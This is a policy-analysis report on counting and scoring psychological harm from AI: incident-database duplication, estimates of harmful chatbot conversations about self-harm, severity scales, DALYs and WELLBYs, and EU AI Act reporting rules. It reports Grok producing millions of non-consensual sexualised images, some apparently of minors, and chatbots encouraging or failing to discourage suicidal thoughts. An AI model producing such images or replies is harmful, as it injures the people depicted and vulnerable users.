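In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress them. Grok posted the resulting images publicly. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports around 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which 23,000 probably showed minors.

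This is one of at least ten entries about Grok's sexualised images in the OECD monitor between 2 January and 3 February 2026. The four-day window explains only part of the duplication. Two entries are both dated 5 January: OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Sexualized Deepfake Images, Triggers International Investigations* (2026) and OECD's *EU Investigates Grok AI for Generating Illegal Deepfake Child Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). The software apparently classified the images and the European Union's response to them as different events. There is more reason for one of the February entries to be separate, because it concerns images that Grok produced after xAI had announced restrictions (OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions*, 2026). Eight of the ten entries are from January. At least five of the ten list "Psychological" as a type of harm,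 so a monthly count of psychological incidents would show a jump.

The AI Incident Database has essentially one entry for the same episode, *Incident 1329*, which collects 29 reports under the date 25 December 2025. Two people are named as harmed parties, the British politician Jess Asato and Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis. The others are X users, the general public, "epistemic integrity" and privacy. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, is not listed, although at least four of the 29 reports are about her and she has sued xAI for emotional distress.

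Good also has her own entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1385*, for images that Grok made of her after her death. An editor's note describes it as part of Incident 1329, and its only source, a *Mother Jones* article, is also one of the 29 reports in that larger entry. Even so, automatic labelling put Incident 1329 in the risk category "exposure to toxic content" and Incident 1385 in "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

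Neither the main entry nor the OECD's summary gives the number of people depicted. If each person appeared in ten images on average, 3 million images would show 300,000 people. At a hundred images each, they would show 30,000. In either case, counting incidents understates the number of people by several orders of magnitude, whether the count is one or the OECD's ten. Researchers can ask people directly in surveys, covered later in this report, whether someone has made such an image of them.

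At the opposite extreme, a woman in Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate thousands of explicit images from a childhood photograph. Her case also has one entry in the AI Incident Database. The editors dated it 15 August 2026, the date of a newspaper report, because a more precise chronology might help someone identify her. This precaution is sensible, but it means that a date in the database can be a publication date even when the editors know more about when the events happened.

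Financial harm is often easier to separate into cases than psychological harm. A victim of fraud has a sum, a date and often a police report, which is enough for a news story and so for a database entry. In Atherton's list of new entries, a couple in Ottawa who lost CA$177,023 to a fake Elon Musk have their own incident, and so does the owner of a play school in India who lost about $1,080. Some fraud victims do share an entry, including 5,000 Swedish investors. The sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico, are also recorded as a single incident. Ranking types of harm by number of incidents would therefore count one person's loss the same as harm to a whole school.

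Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, call this problem multiplicity. They propose the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known one. Editors can attach variants to the original entry without giving each a number. This keeps the database readable, but someone would have to submit the variants from the Grok episode, and most people in the images have good reasons not to.

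So much harm goes unreported that overcounting may matter little when estimating the number of victims. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. Duplicates are a bigger problem for measuring trends, because they increase with press coverage. If journalists took more interest in chatbots one year, chatbots would appear to have done more harm that year.

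### Composite narratives about self-harm

Some reports describe a pattern of harm across many people rather than a particular case. Mengesha and colleagues call these composite narratives. Journalists often write them when individual cases are private or too alike to tell apart, so they are common for psychological harm. They are hard to count because each is one entry, but the pattern it describes may involve thousands of people, and the report rarely gives enough information to estimate how many.

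The paper's main case study shows how much this choice matters. It first defines its question in a format called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). The subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity for harm arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The answer is the number of such conversations, which the paper compares for 2024 and 2025.

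Mengesha and colleagues used an LLM to find matches in the AI Incident Database. The LLM assessed from each incident's title, description and alleged parties whether the subject and the risk event matched, and it estimated how many instances of harm the incident contained. For 2024 it found 2 full matches, both suicides, with an assessed harm count of 2. For 2025 it found 12 matches, with an assessed harm count of between 10,014 and 110,025.

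Six of the 12 matches were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were safety tests in which researchers had drawn bad replies out of chatbots, and three were composite narratives:

- a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the platform Character.AI;
- a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts;
- an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms, including self-harm.

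The second and third account for nearly all of the increase. OpenAI's statement gives the number of users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. These users have given a chatbot the opportunity to respond badly, but the number doesn't measure how often it did. Much of the "harm" in the 2025 figure may therefore be exposure, meaning occasions when harm could have occurred.

The LLM judged fairly well which incidents matched. For the chatbot question, its agreement with human raters averaged 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much like Krippendorff's alpha, while the humans' agreement with each other averaged 0.68. However, there were only four human raters, and one perfect score may mean that someone had seen the LLM's labels. The jump comes from the estimated size of the harm, for which the paper gives no such comparison.

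In the OECD monitor, matches rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and composite narratives reduced these 85 entries to four individual cases, one for 2024 and three for 2025.

The number of individual cases tripled in both databases, from 2 to 6 in one and from 1 to 3 in the other. With numbers this small, one lawsuit more or less would change the result. The paper's procedure requires at least three full matches in each period before it reports a trend, and the AI Incident Database has only two for 2024. The matches can support only a lower bound, which is mainly how Mengesha and colleagues use them.

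The SORT question is about conversations, but databases record cases, and a single suicide may follow thousands of messages. Databases will almost never record a harmful reply that leads to no visible injury.

### Estimating harmful conversations

The paper therefore estimates the number of conversations from other sources. No public source counts them directly, so it combines proxy measures, which are countable things used in place of the thing one wants to know. (Where no proxies exist, the method turns to experts, and if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, it gives no estimate.) The steps are easiest to follow for December 2025:

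1. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users, of whom about 18% were in the United States, or 153 million.
2. ChatGPT received a little over 60% of web traffic to the main chatbots. Scaling up for the others gives about 243 million US users.
3. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure it produced by searching its own conversation logs. Applied to everyone, this gives about 365,000 relevant conversations a week.
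4. OpenAI had also published test results from which the paper derives a share of undesired replies: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. For December this means about 29,000 harmful conversations a week.

The monthly counts add up to an exposure, or number of relevant conversations, of 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Harmful conversations rise from 2.4 million to 4 million over the same period. Harm per exposure, the share of relevant conversations that are harmful, therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.33.

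Harm per exposure in 2025 is therefore (4/2.4)/(12/4), or about 0.56, times its 2024 level. The paper prints this as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which inverts the fraction, since 3/1.7 is about 1.8. The error doesn't affect the stated result or the conclusion.

Mengesha and colleagues sort such results into four trajectories: "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "receding" if both fall, "mitigating" if only exposure rises, and "concentrating" if only harm per exposure rises. The self-harm question is mitigating. The average conversation of this kind became safer, but there were so many more of them that the number of harmful ones grew by 1.6 million, an increase that someone who looked only at the rate might have missed. From the databases alone, a reader would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

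On the paper's own inputs, weekly harmful conversations increased until the summer of 2025 and then fell back to roughly where they had started, which the annual totals don't show. In January 2024 there were about 34 million US users, which by the same steps gives about 31,000 harmful conversations a week, slightly more than the 29,000 in December 2025. The paper acknowledges that its method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but it was probably no longer rising by the end of 2025.

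The paper tries to quantify the uncertainty in the estimates. It assumes that the true harm in each year lies between half and double the estimate with 95% probability, and that exposure is accurate to within a factor of 1.5. It then draws many random combinations of harm and exposure values and classifies each. After an adjustment for draws that give conflicting trend directions, the weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

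The same method gives a much firmer result for self-driving cars, where US manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million, so incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The method puts a 91% weight on mitigating. The result is firmer in large part because the crash count is more reliable, and the paper treats it as accurate to within 10%.

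### What rests on one company's figures

The self-harm estimate is less well supported than its use of surveys, traffic data and user numbers suggests. The paper calculates the number of harmful conversations by multiplying exposure by the share of replies that OpenAI reports as undesired. It then divides by exposure, so the user numbers and the 0.15% cancel out, except that busier months count for more. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 therefore essentially reflects OpenAI's own report that its newer models reply better.

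That report may well be accurate, but it doesn't fully suit this purpose. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, and replies in ordinary ones were presumably better, so 2.4 million and 4 million may both be too high. There were no data for models before GPT-4o, so the paper assumes the same 60% for them. Some users choose older models, and replies can get worse over long conversations, which feature in the best-known cases. An undesired reply is also only a proxy for psychological harm, because some users will have ignored it and others may have been hurt by a reply that passed the test.

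The largest assumption is that the figures apply to other companies. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and other chatbots may not have improved as quickly. The table below is based on the assumptions that other platforms handled 35% of relevant conversations in 2025 and that all platforms started at 60% undesired replies in 2024. It uses the paper's exposure figures, uncertainty factors and classification rules.

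| Other platforms in 2025 | Harmful conversations, 2025 | Harm per exposure, 2025 | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved as much as ChatGPT | 4.0 million | 0.33 | 59% | 32% | 10% |
| Improved half as much | 4.6 million | 0.38 | 45% | 43% | 11% |
| Did not improve | 5.1 million | 0.43 | 32% | 56% | 12% |

Harm per exposure falls in every row. It would fall even if every relevant conversation on the other platforms had gone badly in 2025, because ChatGPT improved enough, and accounts for enough of total use, to outweigh them. The direction of the change is therefore fairly robust, provided that OpenAI's percentages are right and that other platforms were no better than ChatGPT to begin with. Confidence in that direction is not robust, because the paper's own classifier would give most weight to "unclassifiable" if the other platforms did not improve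 at all.

The conclusion about the end of 2025 is less certain, because whether the problem was shrinking or growing by then depends on companies other than OpenAI. If 40% of use were on platforms that had not improved, there would have been about 105,000 harmful conversations a week in December, more than three times as many as in January 2024. As of May 2026, Google had not published how many Gemini users have such conversations.

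The paper's exposure estimate has a similar weakness, because it applies OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.15% to every platform and all 24 months. Its threefold rise in exposure therefore reflects only a threefold rise in users. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT, but platforms like it are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and these platforms separately, since an average dominated by ChatGPT could improve while replies to the most vulnerable users got worse.

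## How severity is scored without a bill or a casualty count

Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful conversations gave the same weight to a reply that left someone uneasy as to one that preceded a suicide. Severity scales are meant to distinguish such cases. They can measure physical harm in deaths and financial harm in money, but distress has no obvious unit.

### The OECD's reporting form

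The common reporting form that Perset and colleagues drew up for the OECD has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory fields include severity, with the options hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, and type of harm, with "psychological" as one of the options. An optional field records quantities, with options for economic losses, deaths, injuries, the number of people or groups affected, compensation and "other".

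Someone reporting Allan Brooks's case could tick "psychological" but would have little to enter as a quantity except one affected person and any compensation a court awards him. They could enter a questionnaire score or the number of months in therapy under "Other", but two people would be unlikely to choose the same measure. The form has a field for when the incident first occurred but none for when it ended, so three weeks of distress looks the same as three years unless the description includes the duration.

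The OECD's own monitor has a simpler severity field, which distinguishes hazards, injuries and deaths. Perset and colleagues describe it as "mostly related to physical harm". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an LLM fills in the severity and the type of harm from three news articles when the incident enters the monitor, so a case of depression that journalists report months later would not change the rating.

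The OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers dozens of cases in which doctors linked chatbots to psychosis, suicides and a murder. It lists the harm types as "Physical (death)" and "Psychological", but gives the severity as "AI incident", which only distinguishes it from a hazard. This one rating covers both the murder and the case of a man in one of the entry's articles who became dependent on the chatbot DeepSeek and suffered from anxiety and declining social skills.

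### The MIT tracker's five levels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each type of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). FutureTech, an MIT research group, published the criteria for the ten original types when it asked experts how severe the harm from 24 AI risks was likely to be. The table gives the criteria for four of these types.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Privacy |
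|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None to $10,000 | None to moderately offensive | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Highly offensive content to misinformation affecting thousands | Up to 1,000 people identifiable |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment to incitement affecting thousands | Up to 1 million people identifiable |
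| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Large coordinated attacks to mass radicalisation | More than 1 million people, to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity | $100 billion or more | Societal breakdown to a global breakdown of truth and trust | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

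The printed criteria don't cover psychological harm, so they don't show how much distress would separate "minor" from "substantial". They contain a few oddities even for harms that are easy to count, such as the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Public trust appears only at level 5, for a global breakdown, so a moderate loss of trust in recordings has no level. The privacy criteria come closest to a model for distress because they mostly count people and don't require a financial loss, but a count of people would not distinguish embarrassment from depression.

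*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how an LLM assigns the severity levels in two steps. The LLM first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms they mention. In a second request, it rates each harm from this list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. The tool also stores a short justification for every rating. Spot checks of an earlier version suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. These differences were more common for harms without numerical criteria, so ratings of distress may be less reliable.

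MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a later pilot test of how well people agree, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten types of harm in each of ten incidents. They agreed at only 0.31 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a rating of 1 against 4 counts nine times as heavily as 1 against 2. Several LLMs agreed at least as well with the consensus the reviewers later reached through discussion, but 0.31 is a low standard, and a consensus is probably easier to match than one person's first impression. Because the pilot used ten types of harm, it seems to have left out the psychological type.

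Mylius does not claim that a severity level means the same thing for every type of harm, but people using the levels can easily overlook this. MIT FutureTech told its experts to choose the highest level if a risk involved several types of harm, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a preset search that sorts incidents by their highest rating. Both methods treat a "severe" privacy breach as comparable with mass casualties.

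### Two meanings of "negligible"

In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, "negligible" covers both slight harm and incidents with no reported harm of that type. For example, a fake Elon Musk defrauded a couple in Ottawa. If the articles about them mention only the money, their psychological harm would probably be rated negligible, even if the loss ruined their lives. The rating would be the same if a journalist had asked and found them merely annoyed.

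The difference between the two meanings matters little for deaths, which news reports rarely omit, but a great deal for distress, because journalists often have no access to the victims or no reason to ask about it. If a chart shows negligible psychological harm for most incidents, the reason could be that AI seldom distresses people or that reporters seldom write about the distress.

CSET's 2021 scale distinguished negligible harm from harm of unknown severity. In the AI Incident Database, "negligible" meant a minor inconvenience or expense that was easily remedied, and annotators marked the severity of 16 incidents as "unclear/unknown". One weakness of the scale was that its definitions of minor, moderate and severe harm referred to injuries, property, civil liberties and other interests but not to distress. A separate code for "not reported" would be a simple improvement to the current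 tracker.

### Why large cases stop at level 3

The lack of a unit for distress can affect which incidents governments hear about. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination and tried them on ten incidents. One criterion requires harm at level 4 or 5. The ten incidents included the Grok images, which users generated at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, and the psychological harm that several companies' chatbots caused users.

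According to Gomez and colleagues, neither case reached level 4 in any category, because distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity don't match the existing descriptions of severity. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores across categories. Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents with a shared cause together, so that millions of images count as one large harm rather than millions of small ones.

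The paper is inconsistent about whether this solves the problem. It says the combined assessment raised the severity of both cases enough to escalate them, but it also reports that neither passed level 3 in any category. The grouping may show only that people would judge the total to be severe. That judgement seems right for the Grok images, but another assessor could reject it without breaking any rule of the scale.

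Gomez and colleagues also want severity to depend on who suffers the harm. The same fake nude image may do more damage to a 13-year-old than to an adult, and a chatbot that agrees with everything is more dangerous to someone with psychosis. Companies already try to predict users' ages and detect signs of mental illness, but existing severity scales don't account for either.

### Clinical questionnaires

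Other fields have measured distress on common scales for much longer. Clinicians usually use a questionnaire. The GAD-7, which the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and colleagues published in 2006, lists seven symptoms of anxiety, such as being unable to stop worrying. People rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The ratings add up to a score between 0 and 21, with mild anxiety starting at 5, moderate at 10 and severe at 15. The PHQ-9 works the same way for depression, with nine symptoms and a maximum of 27.

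These questionnaires are cheap and well tested, and they need no outside observer, but they cover only the listed symptoms. Brooks might have had a low anxiety score while he was most convinced of his discovery, and a much higher one after he learned that it was false. Neither questionnaire covers humiliation or the cause of the symptoms. Researchers need an earlier score from the same person, or a comparison group, to attribute a score to AI.

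Cut-offs are a poor fit for harm that affects many people slightly. In an invented example, a technology raises everyone's GAD-7 score by one point in a population of a million, 3% of whom had scored 9. Then 30,000 people would reach the cut-off of 10 for moderate anxiety, but a count of moderate cases would miss the same rise in nearly everyone else. Average scores avoid this problem but don't show whether a few people became much worse.

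### Disability-adjusted life years

Questionnaires can't compare a month of anxiety with a broken leg or a death. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) can, because it expresses all of them as lost years of healthy life. The Global Burden of Disease Study, an international project that estimates the harm from hundreds of diseases and injuries, uses it to rank causes of ill health. Santomauro, Purcell and colleagues (2023), in *Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment*, explain the calculation for anxiety disorders. The DALY is the sum of two parts:

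- years of life lost, which for each death is the remaining life expectancy;
- years lived with disability, which for an episode of known length is the number of people × the disability weight × the duration in years.

The disability weight runs from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The study's researchers derive it from surveys in which members of the public read short descriptions of two people and say which is healthier. In the 2019 edition, the weight was 0.030 for mild anxiety (95% uncertainty interval 0.018 to 0.046), 0.133 for moderate and 0.523 for severe.

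If a million people have mild anxiety for a month, they lose 1,000,000 × 0.030 × 1/12 = 2,500 years of healthy life. That is about 22 hours each. The total depends heavily on the weight and the duration:

| Disability weight | One week | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 (mild, lower bound) | 346 | 1,500 | 18,000 |
| 0.030 (mild) | 577 | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| 0.046 (mild, upper bound) | 885 | 3,833 | 46,000 |
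| 0.133 (moderate) | 2,558 | 11,083 | 133,000 |
| 0.24 (Dutch pupils with anxiety) | 4,615 | 20,000 | 240,000 |

The last weight comes from *Adolescent anxiety and depression*, a survey of 53,894 secondary school pupils in the Netherlands. This weight is an average over all pupils with anxiety, not only mild cases, and includes the effect of any other conditions they had. The closest equivalent in Santomauro and colleagues is 0.141, the average for Australian adults with an anxiety disorder, excluding the effect of other conditions. Someone estimating harm to teenagers could get a considerably higher total by choosing the Dutch figure, without any new evidence about AI.

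Santomauro and colleagues remove the effect of other conditions, such as back pain, with the formula 1 − (1 − total weight)/(1 − weight of the other conditions). If a person's total weight is 0.20 and other conditions account for 0.10, anxiety accounts for 1 − 0.80/0.90, or about 0.11. The formula can't separate anxiety that a chatbot caused from anxiety the user already had, so an estimate for AI would need the number of additional cases.

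The method also leaves out distress that falls short of a disorder. The weight of 0.030 is for people who meet the criteria for an anxiety disorder with mild symptoms, so applying it to everyone who felt uneasy after seeing a deepfake would exaggerate the harm. Humiliation and distrust have no weight unless they lead to illness. The Global Burden of Disease Study counts suicide as a separate cause of death, so an estimate based only on mental disorders would omit the most serious chatbot cases.

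Severity also depends on whether people get treatment. Santomauro and colleagues estimate that the average weight for the Australians would have been 0.188 with no treatment and 0.056 if everyone had received the best available. The same chatbot could therefore do more than three times as much measured harm per case where treatment is unavailable as where everyone gets the best treatment. Earlier editions of the study did not capture such differences because they applied the split between mild, moderate and severe anxiety from a single 1997 Australian survey to the whole world.

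### Life satisfaction

Surveys of life satisfaction don't require a diagnosis. Respondents usually rate how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. A change of one point for one person for one year is a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The value of a change is the number of people × the change in points × the duration in years × the value of a WELLBY.

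If a million people each lost a tenth of a point of life satisfaction for a month, they would lose about 8,300 WELLBYs in total, worth £108 million at the central value. This calculation counts humiliation even when it doesn't cause illness. It also counts a loss of trust if that makes people less satisfied with their lives, but a viewer can become more suspicious of videos without being any less happy.

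Small changes are also difficult to measure. Life satisfaction scores typically have a standard deviation of around 2 points, so a study would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a point. Researchers would also need a good comparison group before they could attribute the difference to AI, because people who use chatbots heavily may have been lonelier or less satisfied to begin with. Brief distress may not show up at all in a survey taken a month later.

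### Court awards

Courts put a price on distress when they award damages for it. In the European Union, Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for material or non-material damage from a breach of the regulation. In the leading case, *Österreichische Post*, Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to predict people's political leanings. A man whom it linked to a particular party said that this had upset and humiliated him, and he asked for €1,000.

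In May 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that claimants seeking compensation must prove a breach, damage, and a causal link between them, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness. This is almost the opposite of a severity scale, under which slight distress counts as negligible. Later that year, in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, the court accepted that fear of future misuse of stolen data can be damage in itself. In *Scalable Capital* (2024), it added that the damage from a data breach is not inherently less significant than a physical injury.

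National courts decide the amounts, which can be small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for people who had merely lost control of their data when strangers collected it from Facebook. At that rate a million victims would be owed €100 million. If only one in a thousand sued, the awards would come to €100,000, so total awards may depend more on access to lawyers than on the amount of harm.

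The method also leaves out distress when nobody broke a relevant law. A woman in the EU might have a claim under the GDPR if someone altered her photograph with Grok. But Brooks's distress came from what ChatGPT told him and may not have involved any misuse of his data. He is suing in the United States under other laws. A general loss of trust has no obvious claimant.

### Whether small harms add up

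DALYs and WELLBYs both assume that many small losses can equal one large one. The death of a 40-year-old with 45 years of life expectancy left counts as 45 DALYs, so the 2,500 years in the example equal about 56 such deaths. Many people would find this absurd. A government that had to choose between saving 56 people and sparing a million people a month of mild anxiety should surely save the 56.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended this intuition in 1998 with the case of Jones, who is trapped by electrical equipment in a television station and suffering painful shocks. To free him at once, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argued that it should interrupt the match however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint that compares with Jones's. Adding up the viewers' disappointment doesn't change this, since nobody experiences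 the total.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross replied that people often accept small risks of death for minor benefits, for example when they drive to a shop for headache tablets. If millions of people make the trip, a few will die. Anyone who thinks the trips are reasonable seems to accept that enough small benefits can outweigh a death.

This reply is persuasive about adding up harms in general, but it doesn't show that the rate of exchange is right. The DALY calculation implies that a 40-year-old should accept a 1 in 18,000 chance of dying to avoid a month of mild anxiety. Some people would, but many probably would not, and they could reject the figure of 56 deaths while still agreeing that a million cases of anxiety are serious. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has defended a middle position, which is to add up smaller harms only when each is serious enough to compare with the larger one.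 Under this view, a million cases of mild anxiety might outweigh a smaller number of severe depressions but not a death.

The objection is weaker when the small harms happen to the same person, as they did to Brooks, because that person experiences the total. It is also weaker if whoever publishes a total shows how the harm is distributed. The same 2,500 years could represent a month of mild anxiety for a million people or a month of severe anxiety for about 57,000, and a government might reasonably treat the second case as more urgent.

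### Use on AI harm so far

Researchers already give chatbot users questionnaires about symptoms, and *Österreichische Post* shows that courts can consider distress caused by an algorithm's output. If a court awarded Brooks or Ashley St. Clair damages for emotional distress, the award would put a monetary figure on one of the best-known cases. There appears to be no published estimate of AI's psychological harm in DALYs or WELLBYs.

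Most of the inputs needed to calculate disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) are missing. The arithmetic would be easy, but it requires knowing how many additional people became ill because of AI, how ill they were and for how long. The OECD form has a field for the number of people affected, but none for the severity or duration of their illness.

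## What the law requires companies to report

The OECD's form is voluntary, and incident databases depend on what people choose to publish. A law can require a company to report harm that no journalist has heard about, and the company often holds the best evidence, such as the conversation itself. Such laws are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California passed two reporting laws that autumn, one about catastrophes and one about companion chatbots.

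### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to report ordinary incidents. They must report a "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), this is an incident or malfunction that involves an AI system and results, directly or indirectly, in one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
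- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The AI Act's definition is close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, but the OECD also includes harm to the health of "groups of people" and harm to "communities". The AI Act uses neither phrase, so a general loss of trust in recordings does not clearly fit its definition.

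In September 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which explains how to apply the definition. It lists several kinds of serious harm to health, including a condition that requires hospitalisation and a "serious psychological disease". A disease is serious if it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. The girl in Louisiana might meet this test, because she skipped meals and for several days did no schoolwork. Humiliation without illness would not meet it, nor would mild anxiety in a million people who could all still function day to day.

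The AI system must also have caused the harm. The Commission's test is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the incident or malfunction (but-for causation). It is enough that the harm probably would not have occurred. The link can be indirect, as when a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone and a bank then refuses a loan. However, the draft excludes harm from unexpected errors by users. A company might argue that believing a chatbot to be sentient is such an error, although so many cases have been published that it is hard to call the error unexpected.

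The words "incident or malfunctioning" may be a bigger obstacle. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as documented. An app built to undress people in photographs is working as intended when it does that, so its maker could argue that neither term applies.

A footnote adds that any judgement of seriousness should normally consider how large and widespread the harm is, and also "its monetary value". The draft sets a minimum for property damage, more than 5% of the purchase price, but it sets none for distress and gives no way to price it. The available methods produce very different amounts. Companies will find it easier to put a monetary value on a hospital stay than on months of shame, though the footnote doesn't make that value decisive.

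Sexual images made without consent might instead count as a breach of fundamental rights, which include dignity and privacy. The Act doesn't require such a breach to be serious, but the Commission proposes reading it to cover only breaches that significantly interfere with these rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity. The scale requirement would probably exclude images of ten people at one school, but not the Grok images.

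### Deadlines and the postponed start

The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition of the current text, sets out the reporting procedure. Together with the draft guidance, it gives these steps:

1. An organisation that uses the system and identifies a serious incident tells the provider, usually the company that developed it, within 24 hours.
2. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it has established that a causal link is at least reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several EU countries.
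3. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. If it lacks information, it can send an incomplete report first.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and the national authorities notify the Commission.

These deadlines suit slow harm fairly well because they start when the company learns of the incident rather than when the harm began. But a company may never learn that someone became depressed weeks after using its product.

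Article 73 also applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and migration, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as machinery and lifts. General-purpose chatbots and image generators are on neither list. A chatbot sold as a medical device could be high-risk, but its maker would report harm to health under medical device law and use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights.

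The rules have not taken effect even for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Reporting now starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the new dates concern the classification of high-risk systems and the duties attached to it. The reporting duty, Article 73, is in a different chapter, but it can't apply to high-risk systems until the law classifies them.

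The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out almost two months after that. Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026, and no final version appears to have followed, so the phrase "serious psychological disease" could still change before any company has to apply it.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

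A separate duty has applied to the most capable models behind chatbots since August 2025. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A Code of Practice drafted by independent experts sets out the details of reporting.

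The code explicitly includes psychological harm. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to report serious harm to a person's "mental and/or physical" health within 15 days of learning, or suspecting with reasonable likelihood, that their model was involved. The deadline is 10 days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

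The required information also suits psychological harm better than the OECD's form does. Signatories give the incident's start and end dates, or their best estimates, so a report could show that Allan Brooks's delusion lasted three weeks. They describe the victim or affected group, the chain of events, and the model outputs that contributed. To find incidents, they agree to review sources such as news reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users about any direct reporting channels. They may add similar incidents to an existing report, so the number of reports would not show how many people were harmed.

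Every provider of such a model must comply with Article 55, but the code binds only companies that sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model would generally not be among them.

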